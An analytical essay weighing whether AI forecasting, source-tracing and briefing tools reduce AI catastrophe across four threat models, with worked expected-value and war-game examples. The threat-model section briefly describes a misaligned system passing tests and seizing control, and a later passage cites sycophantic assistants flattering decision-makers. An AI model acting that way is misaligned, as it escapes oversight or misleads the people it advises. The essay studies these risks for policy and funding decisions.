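# Do AI reasoning tools help against every kind of AI catastrophe?

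## The tools, the four risks and the origin of the claim

AI reasoning tools are AI systems that help people form accurate beliefs and make better decisions. They include forecasters, fact-checkers, programs that trace a claim to its source, and assistants that prepare briefings. Researchers also call them epistemic tools, and call the work of building them "AI for epistemics". Epistemics means how people and institutions come to know things. Since 2024, a fairly small group of writers on AI risk has argued that this work deserves much more money and talent, partly because it would help against almost any danger AI might bring.

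A donor with a million dollars, or an engineer planning the next five years, may accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but not know which kind to work on. AI systems might escape human control, a terrorist might use one to make a weapon, a head of government might use thousands of them to rule without anyone's consent, or people might slowly stop mattering to the institutions that run their lives. Money spent on one of these risks could turn out to be misdirected. The argument for funding reasoning tools instead is that they would help against all four.

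### What the tools would do

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has published designs for many such tools. The designs are sketches of possible products, though simpler versions of some parts already exist. A minister might have one week to decide whether a company may deploy a new AI system across the country's hospitals.

The minister wants to know how likely the system is to cause serious harm, which is too vague a question to score. The forecasting system in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness would first turn it into several precise questions, such as how many incidents hospitals will report by a given date. For each one it would look up a reference class (how often comparable things happened before), search for further evidence, and produce a probability. It would then put the results into plain words and explain how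 the precise questions might differ from what the minister meant to ask. Forethought wants the system to be as accurate as a superforecaster, someone with one of the best records in forecasting contests. It also wants the system to be calibrated, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Forethought concedes that current language models are uneven at this. The weakness matters because some of the most important questions have the fewest precedents.

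Suppose the company's application also cites research in which the system made fewer errors than doctors. The source tracer described in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on collective epistemics would split the application into single claims and tag each one as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It would follow the citations back to the original data, score the reliability of every link, and flag conflicts of interest and circular citations. The minister's staff might learn that four separate reports all rest on one trial that the company paid for. Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier to such a tool, but it warns that errors can accumulate when one language model works on another's output, and that a first version is hard to start because the full system makes most sense at a large scale.

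The briefing assistant would bring this material together. In Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) on what it calls "angels-on-the-shoulder", a user makes a short request and the assistant asks what matters to them, reads their email and other files, and does some preliminary research. It then looks for historical precedents, works out who has a stake in the decision and how much power they hold, generates options, and checks those options for weaknesses. The brief gives a confidence level for each point. The minister can change an assumption and rerun the analysis, and still makes the decision. Forethought prefers this to handing the decision over because it thinks people who outsource too many decisions to AI risk losing their influence altogether.

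Two other kinds of AI application are closely related to these tools. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt sort the most promising applications into three classes: epistemic, coordination-enabling and risk-targeted. They link these classes to the jobs of seeing what the challenges are, agreeing on a strategy and carrying it out.

Coordination tools can help even when the parties already understand their situation. Two AI companies can both know that racing each other is dangerous and keep racing because neither trusts the other to slow down, and a better forecast alone would not give them that trust. An automated negotiator could search for a deal that both prefer, using confidential information that neither would show its rival, and a verification system could check that both keep to the deal.

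Risk-targeted applications each address a single danger. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's examples are automating alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), strengthening information security, and screening to stop people from synthesising new pandemic viruses. These are AI versions of targeted work, which also includes ordinary research and legislation aimed at one risk.

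### Four ways to a catastrophe

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to catastrophe. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has separate entries for four of them on its list of the world's most pressing problems: power-seeking AI systems, catastrophic misuse, extreme power concentration and gradual disempowerment. "AI-enhanced decision making" has its own entry on the same list. The steps that matter for reasoning tools are those where somebody could make a correctable mistake, meaning a decision they would change if they understood the situation better.

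Misalignment means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. In the worst case, a company trains a very capable system that ends up with an unintended goal. The company's tests miss it, or managers explain away the warning signs they find. Perhaps because a rival is close behind, the company gives the system wide access to computers, money and staff, and the system uses that access to take control that people cannot win back. Between training and takeover, people decide how long to test the system, which results should alarm them, and whether to deploy it.

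Misuse requires someone who intends harm. For example, a developer releases a model that can guide a beginner through work that used to require a specialist, or thieves copy the model from the developer's servers. A group gets past the remaining safeguards and uses the model to make a pathogen or attack the networks that a country depends on, and the defenders react too late to contain the damage. Because the attackers act deliberately, most of the correctable mistakes are other people's: the developer who judged the release safe, the supplier who shipped synthetic DNA without checking the order, and the officials who put off paying for disease surveillance.

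Power concentration is the risk that a small group uses AI to gain control that others can no longer check. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom can refuse an order. Once AI systems can do those jobs, a group inside a government or an AI company could make the systems obey it alone, use them to outmanoeuvre courts, rivals and voters, and then stay in power because it no longer depends on people who could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, April 2025), covers the most abrupt version. Here too, the central decisions are deliberate. Legislators, employees and citizens make the other decisions when they give the group access to the AI systems or fail to notice how it is using them.

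Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence that happens without a villain or a decisive event. Firms, public offices and households hand tasks to AI because it does them better or more cheaply. States and companies then depend less on human workers, and therefore less on their taxes, votes and goodwill. Their policies drift away from what those people need, and by the time this is obvious, people have lost the means to reverse it. Each step involves human decisions, but there are millions of them, and most seem sensible to the person making them. In its sketches on strategic awareness, Forethought writes that this kind of failure is very difficult to notice and stop without better tools.

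### Where the claim came from

Much of the idea goes back to Carl Shulman, a researcher who has thought for many years about the effects of very advanced AI, but others wrote it down first. In January 2024 Finnveden opened a series of essays, Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), by saying that most of its projects would be valuable even if AI were guaranteed to be aligned, and that some would matter especially if misaligned AI were inevitable. This is an early form of the robustness claim, although it applied to a long list of projects that also covered the governance of very fast growth and the rights of digital minds. In the essay on epistemics, Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden thanked Shulman for many of the ideas and said he thought most of the existential risk from misaligned AI comes from people who will underestimate a danger that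 turns out to be real. He also wanted good AI advice on other matters, including what to do if destructive technology becomes cheap.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, brought the idea to a wider audience in May 2024 with *The most interesting startup idea I’ve seen recently*. He had come across it that February on a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he credited Shulman with suggesting it first. Todd proposed organisations that would start with ordinary forecasting problems, perhaps in finance, and grow and gain credibility there. Political leaders might use a free version for everyday questions, so that they would already have it when they faced a huge decision about AI. Todd defined the field broadly. It could include methods for getting the truth out of AI systems, among them some interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) that most people would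 class as alignment.

Shulman gave his own account that July on the 80,000 Hours podcast, discussing how trustworthy AI advisers could change government and might have helped the world avoid COVID-19. Finnveden returned to the subject in August with Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He now applied the phrase "unforced errors" to most of the risk of AI takeover and most of the risk of human extinction, which extended the claim to deliberate attacks that competent governments could have prevented. He also distinguished work that improves AI systems' ability to understand and predict the world, relative to their other abilities, from work that gets people to trust the results as much as they deserve and no more.

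In a March 2025 paper, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt turned this into a recommendation about staffing. They thought perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on AI applications that reduce it, and that the share could reasonably pass half by the time those applications become a big deal. Both figures cover all three of their classes of application, so neither is an estimate of how many people should build reasoning tools.

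The Future of Life Foundation, which helps to start new organisations, ran its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* for twelve weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025. It offered each fellow between $25,000 and $50,000 to scope and build pilot projects in epistemics and coordination. According to the announcement, it mattered how well informed and clear-headed people were, whether a reader feared gradual or acute catastrophes. Several of the projects continued afterwards, some with the foundation's support, according to a reply on Forethought's newsletter.

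80,000 Hours followed in September 2025 with a more cautious problem profile, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. The profile treats epistemic and coordination tools together and mentions risk-targeted tools only in a note. It describes the area as immature, with uncertainty about which work would be useful, and suggests that a few hundred thoughtful and entrepreneurial people should enter it for now. It acknowledges that Forethought's researchers are more optimistic about more people than that entering.

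Forethought's design sketches appeared between December 2025 and February 2026. The overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), lists nineteen technologies in five clusters. Three clusters cover the reasoning tools, and the other two cover coordination technology and ways of sharing information with guarantees of privacy. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* discusses a later time, when AI systems do much of the development work and anyone with enough computing power can build strong tools quickly.

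These documents are closely related. Todd and Finnveden both credit Shulman, and the 80,000 Hours profile acknowledges that it draws extensively on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's paper and thanks Vaintrob for her help. The sketches thank Finnveden. Two years of publications show that the idea held the interest of people who know the field well, but they are far from being independent endorsements by several groups.

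### Robust and large

An intervention is robust if it helps under every threat model considered, however small the benefit. For example, better forecasts would be robust if they cut each of the four risks by 1%. A law on DNA synthesis that halved the risk from engineered pathogens but did nothing about the other three would not be robust, though it could prevent far more harm.

In a note to its profile, 80,000 Hours says AI tools for healthcare and education seem "robustly beneficial", but it is less excited about them than about decision-making tools, partly because they seem less able to help the world avoid existential risks.

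Robustness is also stricter than being good on balance. A forecasting system that helped regulators catch misaligned AI, but also helped a faction plan a coup, would fail the test even if it did more good than harm overall. Forethought's claim about tools for strategic awareness is weaker than robustness. It warns that they could empower "unsavoury actors as much as or more than society at large", and its best guess is that they would do good overall. In the sketches on collective epistemics, it calls a healthy information environment "robustly good" even if nobody can name all the ways it would help. That may be right, but checking a benefit against a threat model requires knowing which step it changes.

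Todd writes that making these hard decisions "a little bit better" could be worth a huge amount, and that this is true in "almost any future scenario". The critics roughly accept that the benefit is this broad but doubt that it is so large. They reply that a benefit spread over every risk may be too small to stop any of them.

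## The case that better reasoning helps whichever risk proves largest

Supporters of AI reasoning tools rarely set their argument out step by step. Pieced together from what Todd, 80,000 Hours and Forethought have written, it runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows which of the risks from AI will prove largest.
2. Every one of those risks passes through human decisions.
3. Many of those decisions would go wrong because the people making them misunderstood their situation.
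4. Reasoning tools can correct some of those misunderstandings in time.
5. So the tools would reduce the danger whichever risk proves largest.

Todd says that slightly better decisions would help in "almost any future scenario". He is thinking of judgements such as how likely it is that a system isn't aligned, or how releasing it would affect the economy. People may have to make these judgements while a century of technological progress happens in under five years.

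Few people would dispute the second premise. Yang and Sandberg (2022), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, write that the outcomes of "many, if not all, risk situations" depend on how well human groups perform. They have pandemics and nuclear war in mind as well as AI. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) comes closer to the third premise, arguing that humanity lacks the foresight and coordination to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover.

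The conclusion follows only if the third and fourth premises hold for each risk separately. Suppose misunderstandings cause nearly all the bad decisions about misaligned AI but almost none of the decisions behind a coup. Many bad decisions about AI would still result from misunderstandings, but the tools would do little to stop the coup. The first premise is why a donor would value tools that help in every case. If everyone knew which risk was largest, the tools could still help in every case, but a donor could simply fund work on that risk.

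### Misunderstanding and malice

To support the third premise, 80,000 Hours guesses that truly malicious actors are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions come from misreading a situation, overlooking the consequences, or failing to find a solution that would have been better for everyone. Its examples are institutions ignoring climate scientists for decades, the poor response to early warnings of COVID-19, and wars that every side later regretted. If most people mean well, giving them better tools should prevent more harm than it causes.

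Some of 80,000 Hours' examples support coordination tools better than reasoning tools. One is companies that pollute rivers. A company may know exactly what its waste does and carry on because the harm falls on other people, and a fact-checker wouldn't change that. War is a mixed case. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often choose war over a less destructive settlement because they have trouble sharing information or making commitments the other side can rely on. A better assessment of the rival's army might help with the information problem, but it wouldn't make anyone's promises more reliable.

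80,000 Hours calls its view a generalisation and accepts that a power grab could be an exception. It also cites the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who warns that although the world would be much better off if everyone coordinated with everyone, a single step towards more coordination can do harm because a few people might use it to collude against the rest.

Perhaps 95% of harmful decisions are honest mistakes, but the malicious 5% could still account for most of the danger if the people making them had very capable AI systems.

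In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, Goldhaber and Sourbut of the Future of Life Foundation make the bolder claim that better shared knowledge defends against large-scale risk "whether from mistakes or malice". That could be right if the knowledge helps the people trying to stop an attacker. They add that making sense of the world isn't enough without the will to act and the means to coordinate.

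### Risks that nobody has named

Reasoning tools might also help against dangers that nobody has identified yet. A law on DNA synthesis does nothing about a threat its drafters never imagined, but a good forecasting system might detect early signs of it. Forethought similarly argues that people handle novel challenges better if they can anticipate them.

This idea predates AI reasoning tools. Beckstead's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), contrasted broad and targeted ways of influencing the distant future. Targeted attempts aim at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Broad attempts, such as better education for talented young people, rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. Beckstead described a spectrum between the two and counted improving "our collective wisdom" among the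 promising indirect approaches. In a talk that July, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he contrasted work on specific pivotal challenges with work on humanity's capacity to deal with many possible ones.

Beckstead took broad work seriously because people predict badly. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), he suggested that the worse someone is at predicting a thing, the less their plans should depend on specific predictions about it. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki on effective altruism, collects several thought experiments that make a similar point. In Beckstead's, a reader in 1500 comes across a telephone in a novel and wants future people to communicate quickly over long distances. Sketching telephones would be useless, but he could help by becoming a teacher or defending science against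 its enemies. Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800, who would almost certainly not have guessed the specific problems of later centuries but might have guessed that peace and wisdom would matter.

According to the same entry, Ord replies that the comparison with earlier centuries may be misleading. Most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so targeted work has specific risks to address. He adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work.

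The objection about funding is weaker against AI reasoning tools than against schools or economic growth, since 80,000 Hours knows of only a handful of projects building such tools. The objection about history is harder to answer. The reader in 1500 had to guess centuries ahead, while someone who expects very capable AI within ten years has to guess much less far ahead and already has four specific threats to work on. Protection against unnamed risks is therefore a real benefit of the tools, but the sooner the danger arrives, the smaller that benefit is.

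Beckstead left open whether targeted or broad work was better. He thought targeted plans often had many speculative steps, with little sign of whether they were making progress, and that the ripple effects of broad work were extremely hard to estimate. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose case for prioritising existential risk Beckstead was amending, replied that whether to reduce that risk directly or indirectly was "an altogether separate question".

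The wiki entry also distinguishes the number of causal paths from the number of steps on each. This is useful because reasoning tools can have many paths that are each short. If a minister reads a forecast and delays the release of a dangerous system, that path has two steps. Promoting peace in the hope that a calmer world will handle AI more carefully takes many more. Todd's plan is for leaders to already be using a tool for everyday questions when a huge decision about AI arrives. It covers many risks but is quite specific about whose decisions it is meant to improve.

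Ord offered another way to think about work that cuts across risks. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, which draws on his book, defines a risk factor as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that lowers it. The size of a factor is the difference between the total risk with it and without it. Ord estimated this for war between great powers. He put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that about a tenth of that would disappear if such a war were certain not to happen. By that estimate, great-power war adds between one and two percentage points of risk, although it might never cause an existential catastrophe directly.

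Good collective reasoning could be a security factor in this sense, but calling it one doesn't show how much it would reduce risk. Neither Todd nor 80,000 Hours gives a figure for the effect of reasoning tools, as Ord does for war.

### Gains that compound and failures that differ

Forethought suggests that a small improvement in reasoning might grow, because people with better information and tools can more easily recognise which sources and tools to trust, and so improve their information and tools further. It sees the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples. Bad reasoning can also sustain itself, as when a cult makes its members cut off relatives who question the group.

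AI adds new feedback loops. Text written by today's models becomes training data for later ones, which may inherit its accuracy or its errors. Early systems also shape what users expect, and therefore what kind of system companies can sell. In the past, such loops stayed limited because sustaining them took human effort and because people adapted, for example by finding new ways to check claims after losing faith in old ones. Forethought thinks AI could weaken both limits, because automated labour is cheap and people adapt only at human speed. It thinks reasoning could become much better or much worse than it has ever been.

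This is a reason to start early, but compounding takes time. A 1% advantage that grew by a fifth every year would be only about 2.5% after five years. The loops would have to run much faster than that to turn a slight improvement into a large one before the most important decisions about AI, and Forethought doesn't estimate their speed. The loops could also help a flawed tool, if people trusted it early and then refused to switch.

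In *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, Hadshar (2026) gives an argument that holds even if the benefits of better reasoning don't compound. Many ways of reducing the danger depend on governments passing laws or AI companies adopting policies, and all of them could fail together if they lost political support. Reasoning tools can be built without legislation, so Hadshar considers them "approximately uncorrelated" with other kinds of work, which would make the whole portfolio steadier. A donor who already supports three bills in one parliament might prefer to fund a forecasting system over a fourth bill, even if the bill looked slightly better by itself.

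Hadshar wrote the note in half an hour and deliberately made only the favourable case. Her point is more convincing about building the tools than about their effects. In her own examples, people who understand their interests make Congress more likely to vote itself more money and courts more likely to resist a power grab. Much of the benefit therefore still depends on government. The tools' builders may also depend on AI companies. Todd mentions a trade-off between independence and access to the leading models. A company that opposed safety rules could also withdraw its model from a tool that embarrassed it.

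### What free information is worth

The case for reasoning tools draws on the intuition that knowing more can't hurt. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967, showing that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

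Suppose a regulator must approve or block an AI system, which is either safe or dangerous. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it is safe. Approving a safe system is worth 10 to her, approving a dangerous one is worth −50, and blocking is worth 0 either way. Approval therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so she blocks the system.

Now someone offers her a free test, which gives an alarm for 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones.

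- She will see an alarm with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The system is then probably dangerous, so she blocks it and gets 0.
- She will see no alarm with probability 0.74. The system is then safe with probability 0.72/0.74, or about 97%, so she approves it. Approval is now worth about 8.4.

Before she sees the result, her expected value with the test is 0.26 × 0 + 0.74 × 8.4, or about 6.2, compared with 0 without it.

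The proof for any other numbers is short. Let P(s) be the probability of state s (safe or dangerous), let u(a, s) be the value of action a in that state, and let a* be the action she would choose without the test. Whatever result e she sees, her best action afterwards is worth at least as much as a*:

max over a of Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a*, s)

If we multiply both sides by P(e), the probability of that result, and add up over all the results, the left side becomes the expected value of deciding after the test. On the right, the terms P(e) P(s | e) add up to P(s), which leaves Σₛ P(s) u(a*, s), the expected value of deciding without it. So the test can't make her worse off in expectation, since she could always ignore it and do what she was going to do anyway. It makes her better off in expectation if at least one result she might see would give her a reason to switch to a better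 action.

Better information can raise the expected value of a decision and also raise the risk of catastrophe. Without the test, this regulator blocked every system, so no dangerous one got through. With it, she has a 2% chance of approving a dangerous system, which she accepts because safe systems are valuable. If she had begun 90% sure the system was safe, she would have approved it untested, and the test would have cut the chance of approving a dangerous system from 10% to 1%. Whether better information makes the world safer depends on what people would have done without it. Companies that release AI systems by default are closer to the second case, which is encouraging for the argument.

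Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to people who learn from uncertain evidence. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, showed that it does not hold for people with imprecise probabilities, given the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. That matters for AI, because a minister facing an unprecedented danger may be able to say only that its probability is between 5% and 40%. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the usual answer to apparent exceptions, which is that learning must have a hidden drawback. Even a briefing that costs nothing takes time to read, and Todd expects some of these decisions to allow very little time.

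### Information between rivals

Nobody else changes their behaviour because Good's regulator ran a test. But when rivals react to each other, free and perfectly accurate information can leave everyone worse off.

Two countries, A and B, both claim a territory worth 100. They can sign a treaty that splits it equally, or either can start a war. The winner would take the whole territory, and each side would lose 20 in the fighting. One army is certain to win, but neither government knows which, and each puts its own chances at 50%. Each values war at 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 and the treaty at 50, so they sign.

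Now a free forecast correctly predicts who would win. The stronger country can get 100 − 20 = 80 by fighting, so it rejects the treaty. The weaker one loses the territory and another 20 in the war, ending up with −20. Before the forecast, each country had an even chance of being the stronger, so the forecast lowers each one's expected payoff from 50 to 30.

Refusing to look doesn't help. Suppose each country decides whether to fight without knowing whether the other has read the forecast, and a country that ignores the forecast always signs. These are their average payoffs, with A's first:

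| | B reads the forecast | B ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| A reads the forecast | 30, 30 | 65, 15 |
| A ignores it | 15, 65 | 50, 50 |

A and B each gain by reading the information, whatever the other does. So both read it, and both end up worse off than if it had never existed. Good's proof breaks down because B will act on the information even if A ignores it, so A can no longer get what it would have got before.

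The loss occurs only if the equal split is the only deal available. If coordination tools helped the countries renegotiate, the stronger might take 90 and leave 10, which both would prefer to war, and each would again expect 50 on average. The forecast could also prevent a war caused by overconfidence. If each country wrongly believed it had a 90% chance of winning, each would value war at 70 and fight. A forecast that convinced both that the odds were even would make them prefer the treaty again.

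### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument depends most heavily on its third premise, that catastrophe would come largely from correctable mistakes. The fourth premise may become truer with effort, because developers can improve a tool that forecasts badly and try to get more people to use it. But work on the tools can't change how much of a risk comes from correctable mistakes. If that share is a tenth, even flawless tools that everyone used could remove only about a tenth of the risk.

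That share may differ between risks. Finnveden thinks it is high for misaligned AI. But the leaders of a coup want it to succeed, and better tools could help them. Hadshar hopes that other people would understand what was happening soon enough to stop them.

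## The case that the benefit is too small on any one path

To prevent a catastrophe, somebody has to block the particular path that leads to it, as a vaccine does for one disease. Critics expect AI reasoning tools to help a little on every path, but perhaps not enough to block any one of them. Better public debate about health is limited in the same way, since it helps a little against every disease but may not stop any single epidemic.

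Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this objection bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Writing nine months before GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky imagined someone deploying GPT-4 on Twitter to provide "scientifically literate arguments about everything". He thought this would be cool but wouldn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. If somebody did stop Facebook, he thought an open-source group might destroy the world a year later.

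### Stopping the next developer

Yudkowsky's remark is part of an argument that somebody must carry out what he calls a pivotal act, one powerful enough to prevent everyone else from building an AI that could destroy the world. He expects that two years after the first developer is able to build one, five others will be able to as well, so the danger remains even if the leader holds back. His example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it only as a slight overestimate of the power needed. He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts," because any AI system able to carry one out would itself be dangerous.

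This argument depends on Yudkowsky's assumptions that the next developer is only months behind and that any one developer could destroy the world, so stopping most of them isn't enough. He also assumes that the others don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them.

Events since 2022 support the assumption about speed. Within about a year and a half of GPT-4's release, Anthropic, Google and Meta had released models of roughly similar ability, and anyone could download Meta's. None of those models could destroy the world, so this shows only how quickly ordinary abilities spread. A developer might guard a really dangerous system better.

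Other developments are more encouraging for the tools. Yudkowsky's countdown begins when the first developer has a world-destroying system, but people can build reasoning tools before then, and they have had models at least as good as GPT-4 for more than three years. Attitudes may also have changed. In 2022 Yudkowsky complained that the leaders of some large developers openly disdained talk of AI safety. Raymond Douglas (2025), in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, thought the average head of a leading AI company was "somewhat worried about causing extinction". That makes an agreement easier to imagine, though on Yudkowsky's assumptions a single unworried company would be enough to ruin it.

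He allows one exception. Restraint by the powerful would do more than delay the danger if progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. A supporter of reasoning tools could reply that governments wouldn't need AGI to order such a stop, only to understand why they should. The tools would then have to help persuade every government whose territory could host a dangerous project.

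A calculation shows why the number of developers matters. Suppose six developers could each cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a 50% chance of holding back. The chance that all six hold back is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If better reasoning raised each developer's chance to 60%, the chance for all six would be only about 4.7%. But if each developer started at 90% and better reasoning raised that to 95%, the chance for all six would rise from 53% to 74%. The smaller improvement helps far more because the developers were already careful. A law that bound all six would change the calculation, since one good decision could then replace six.

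### A bar that may be high

Douglas, who supports this kind of work, accepts that a small improvement may not be enough. He suggests that there is a threshold of collective reasoning, coordination and control over institutions beyond which humanity could largely eliminate the existential risks it creates for itself. AI could help society reach it, and a society that got far enough could put off solving the alignment problem for as long as necessary. But he lists several difficulties, the first being that the bar for "good enough" might be "quite high".

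One of Douglas's readers worried that the bar might be higher than anyone should accept, requiring people to coordinate like insects in a colony. Douglas thought this was possible but unlikely, because society probably needs to rule out only a fairly small number of dangerous actions. Another reader doubted that any threshold would make people safe for good. Douglas agreed that the realistic goal was a tipping point after which society could keep solving new problems as they came up. He called the approach very hard, but "not obviously harder than aligning powerful AIs".

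If there is such a threshold, a 1% improvement probably won't take society across it. The improvement still has some value, because nobody knows how close society is to the threshold, and a small improvement has a small chance of being enough. But Douglas is asking for a "massive increase" in collective reasoning and coordination, and his argument gives much less support to a project that would make officials slightly better at forecasting.

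Someone who rejects Yudkowsky's assumptions and doesn't believe in a threshold could still expect little from the tools. People may already know enough, the tools may come too late, companies may build them anyway, or good forecasts may do little to make the world safer.

### People may already know enough

Douglas writes that some people would accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI if faster research might produce cures in time to save them or their families. He counts this among the differences in values that discussion will not reconcile. Someone who feels this way could agree with every forecast a tool produced and still want AI companies to go faster.

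Better reasoning might not bring the two sides together either. One of Douglas's readers asked why it wouldn't instead produce a few factions, each internally peaceful and mostly well informed, but wrong about something crucial and hostile to the others.

The best reply is that people's choices depend on both their values and their beliefs. Suppose the head of an AI company would release a system if the chance of catastrophe were below 5%, and believes it is 2%. If the best estimate is 20%, a tool that convinced her of this would change her decision without changing her values. It would not change the decision of a rival who would accept a 30% chance. The tools can help only with people whose factual mistakes are big enough to change their decisions, and the number of such people will differ from one risk to another.

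Even then, knowing about a danger may not be enough to prevent it. Douglas blames self-inflicted catastrophe on collective action problems, poor steering of institutions and poor reasoning. Reasoning tools mainly address the last. The company head who now believes the 20% figure might still carry on because she expects her rival to release a similar system anyway, and she would need coordination tools to solve that problem.

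### The tools may come too late

Useful technology can take a long time to reach the people who need it. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers had proven the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines based on it arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. It uses the example to argue that extra effort can shorten such delays. A critic could use the same example to argue that reasoning tools will arrive well into an AI emergency, when there may be much less time to recover from a late start than there was in the pandemic.

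Goldhaber and Sourbut, who want to build these tools, say they have a long list of premature and overambitious projects of this kind that achieved very few of their aims. They think getting people to use the tools is plausibly the biggest challenge.

Douglas replies that people could already get far more out of existing models. He thinks Claude 4, Anthropic's model from 2025, might be good enough for any tool that everyone needs. Tools for international coordination or oversight of AI laboratories might need more advanced models, but far fewer people would have to use them. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *gradual paths to collective flourishing* similarly asks why anyone should wait for AGI when many of the building blocks already exist. Douglas concedes that his plan fails if AI progress suddenly becomes very fast.

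A tool that needs few users can still be hard to introduce. Douglas himself says adoption could be very difficult in some areas, including international coordination. A treaty negotiation might involve only a few dozen officials, but some would work for rival governments, and each side would have reason to distrust a tool the other had supplied.

Widespread use doesn't guarantee a benefit either. One of Douglas's readers said that someone in 1980 would have expected the internet to do more for sensible decisions than language models like Claude 4, yet the internet "was not great at this". Another remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative, until platforms began optimising for engagement and found that anger increased it. Douglas fully expects current models to make the situation both better and worse by default. He thinks AI may be easier to steer than the internet was, partly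 because a few companies have so much control over it. That may be true, but anyone worried about power concentration would be uncomfortable relying on that control.

### Companies may build them anyway

Businesses will pay for accurate forecasts and good research assistants, so a donor who funds one may be funding something a company was about to build. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) sets out several versions of this objection. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a charity takes one first, investors may put their money elsewhere, and the tool may soon be no further along than it would have been without the charity. AI may become so good at writing software that anyone can cheaply reproduce the charity's work a few years later. Or new technology may make the work irrelevant, as deep learning did to older translation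 programs.

Forethought accepts that these effects make a large and lasting acceleration hard to achieve. But the market might take a year or two to adjust, and a temporary lead could still matter if it came at a crucial moment. Forethought thinks the speed-up could be only weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, but many months or even years for some others.

Suppose a donor makes a tool available three months sooner. If one crucial decision is equally likely to come at any time in the next five years, there is a 5% chance that it falls in those three months. The donor would therefore get only a twentieth of the benefit of having the tool for the whole five years. The chance would be higher if important decisions were likely to come soon after the tool became possible. Forethought argues that small differences in timing could matter because AI abilities may be changing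 so quickly, and that a slight speed-up could give people a protective tool before the danger it addresses appears. 80,000 Hours worries that if everyone waits for the market, good tools may arrive only after AGI exists.

The best reply to this objection is to choose tools that companies have little reason to build. 80,000 Hours expects financial traders to pay for forecasting but sees much less commercial demand for predictions about other things, or for help with ethical reasoning. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also suggest work that AI will be slow to automate because it needs human input, and datasets that will stay useful when the underlying models change. Todd's proposal that new organisations begin with forecasting problems in finance fits poorly with this reply, because competition would be strongest there. A donor would be paying mostly for the later stage, when the organisation had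 earned enough trust to advise political leaders.

This objection and the previous one can't be equally strong against the same tool. If companies will soon build a good forecaster for governments, it may not be too late; otherwise, a donor can make a real difference by paying for it. Still, both objections could be right about different tools, because companies might build the profitable ones on time while charities finish the others too late to matter.

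### Much can be lost between a forecast and an outcome

Suppose a forecasting system correctly warns the minister from the earlier example that an AI system is likely to harm hospital patients. The minister has to read the warning, believe it over the company's assurances, be willing to block the system, and persuade her colleagues to support her. The regulator then has to enforce the decision. If any of these steps fails, or the company finds another way to deploy the system, the accurate forecast may make no difference to the patients.

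The tool itself can cause trouble at the second step. In July 2025 one of Douglas's readers thought sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was probably the biggest barrier to using AI models as decision-making assistants. If a minister had already decided to approve the system, a sycophantic assistant might give her a well-written brief that made her more confident.

Supporters can reply that targeted work also depends on a chain of steps. For example, an alignment researcher must find a method that works on very capable systems, and a company in a hurry must then use it. The objection is strong only if reasoning tools depend on a longer or less reliable chain than the work they would replace.

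There are also ways to shorten the chain. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, attaches user-written corrections and context to misleading posts, so people see them without looking for a fact-checker. One of Douglas's readers called it probably the most successful recent project of this general kind. Douglas thinks much of what matters is informing powerful decision-makers, which would remove the need to persuade the public first. Both approaches help a warning reach someone, but that person still has to act on it.

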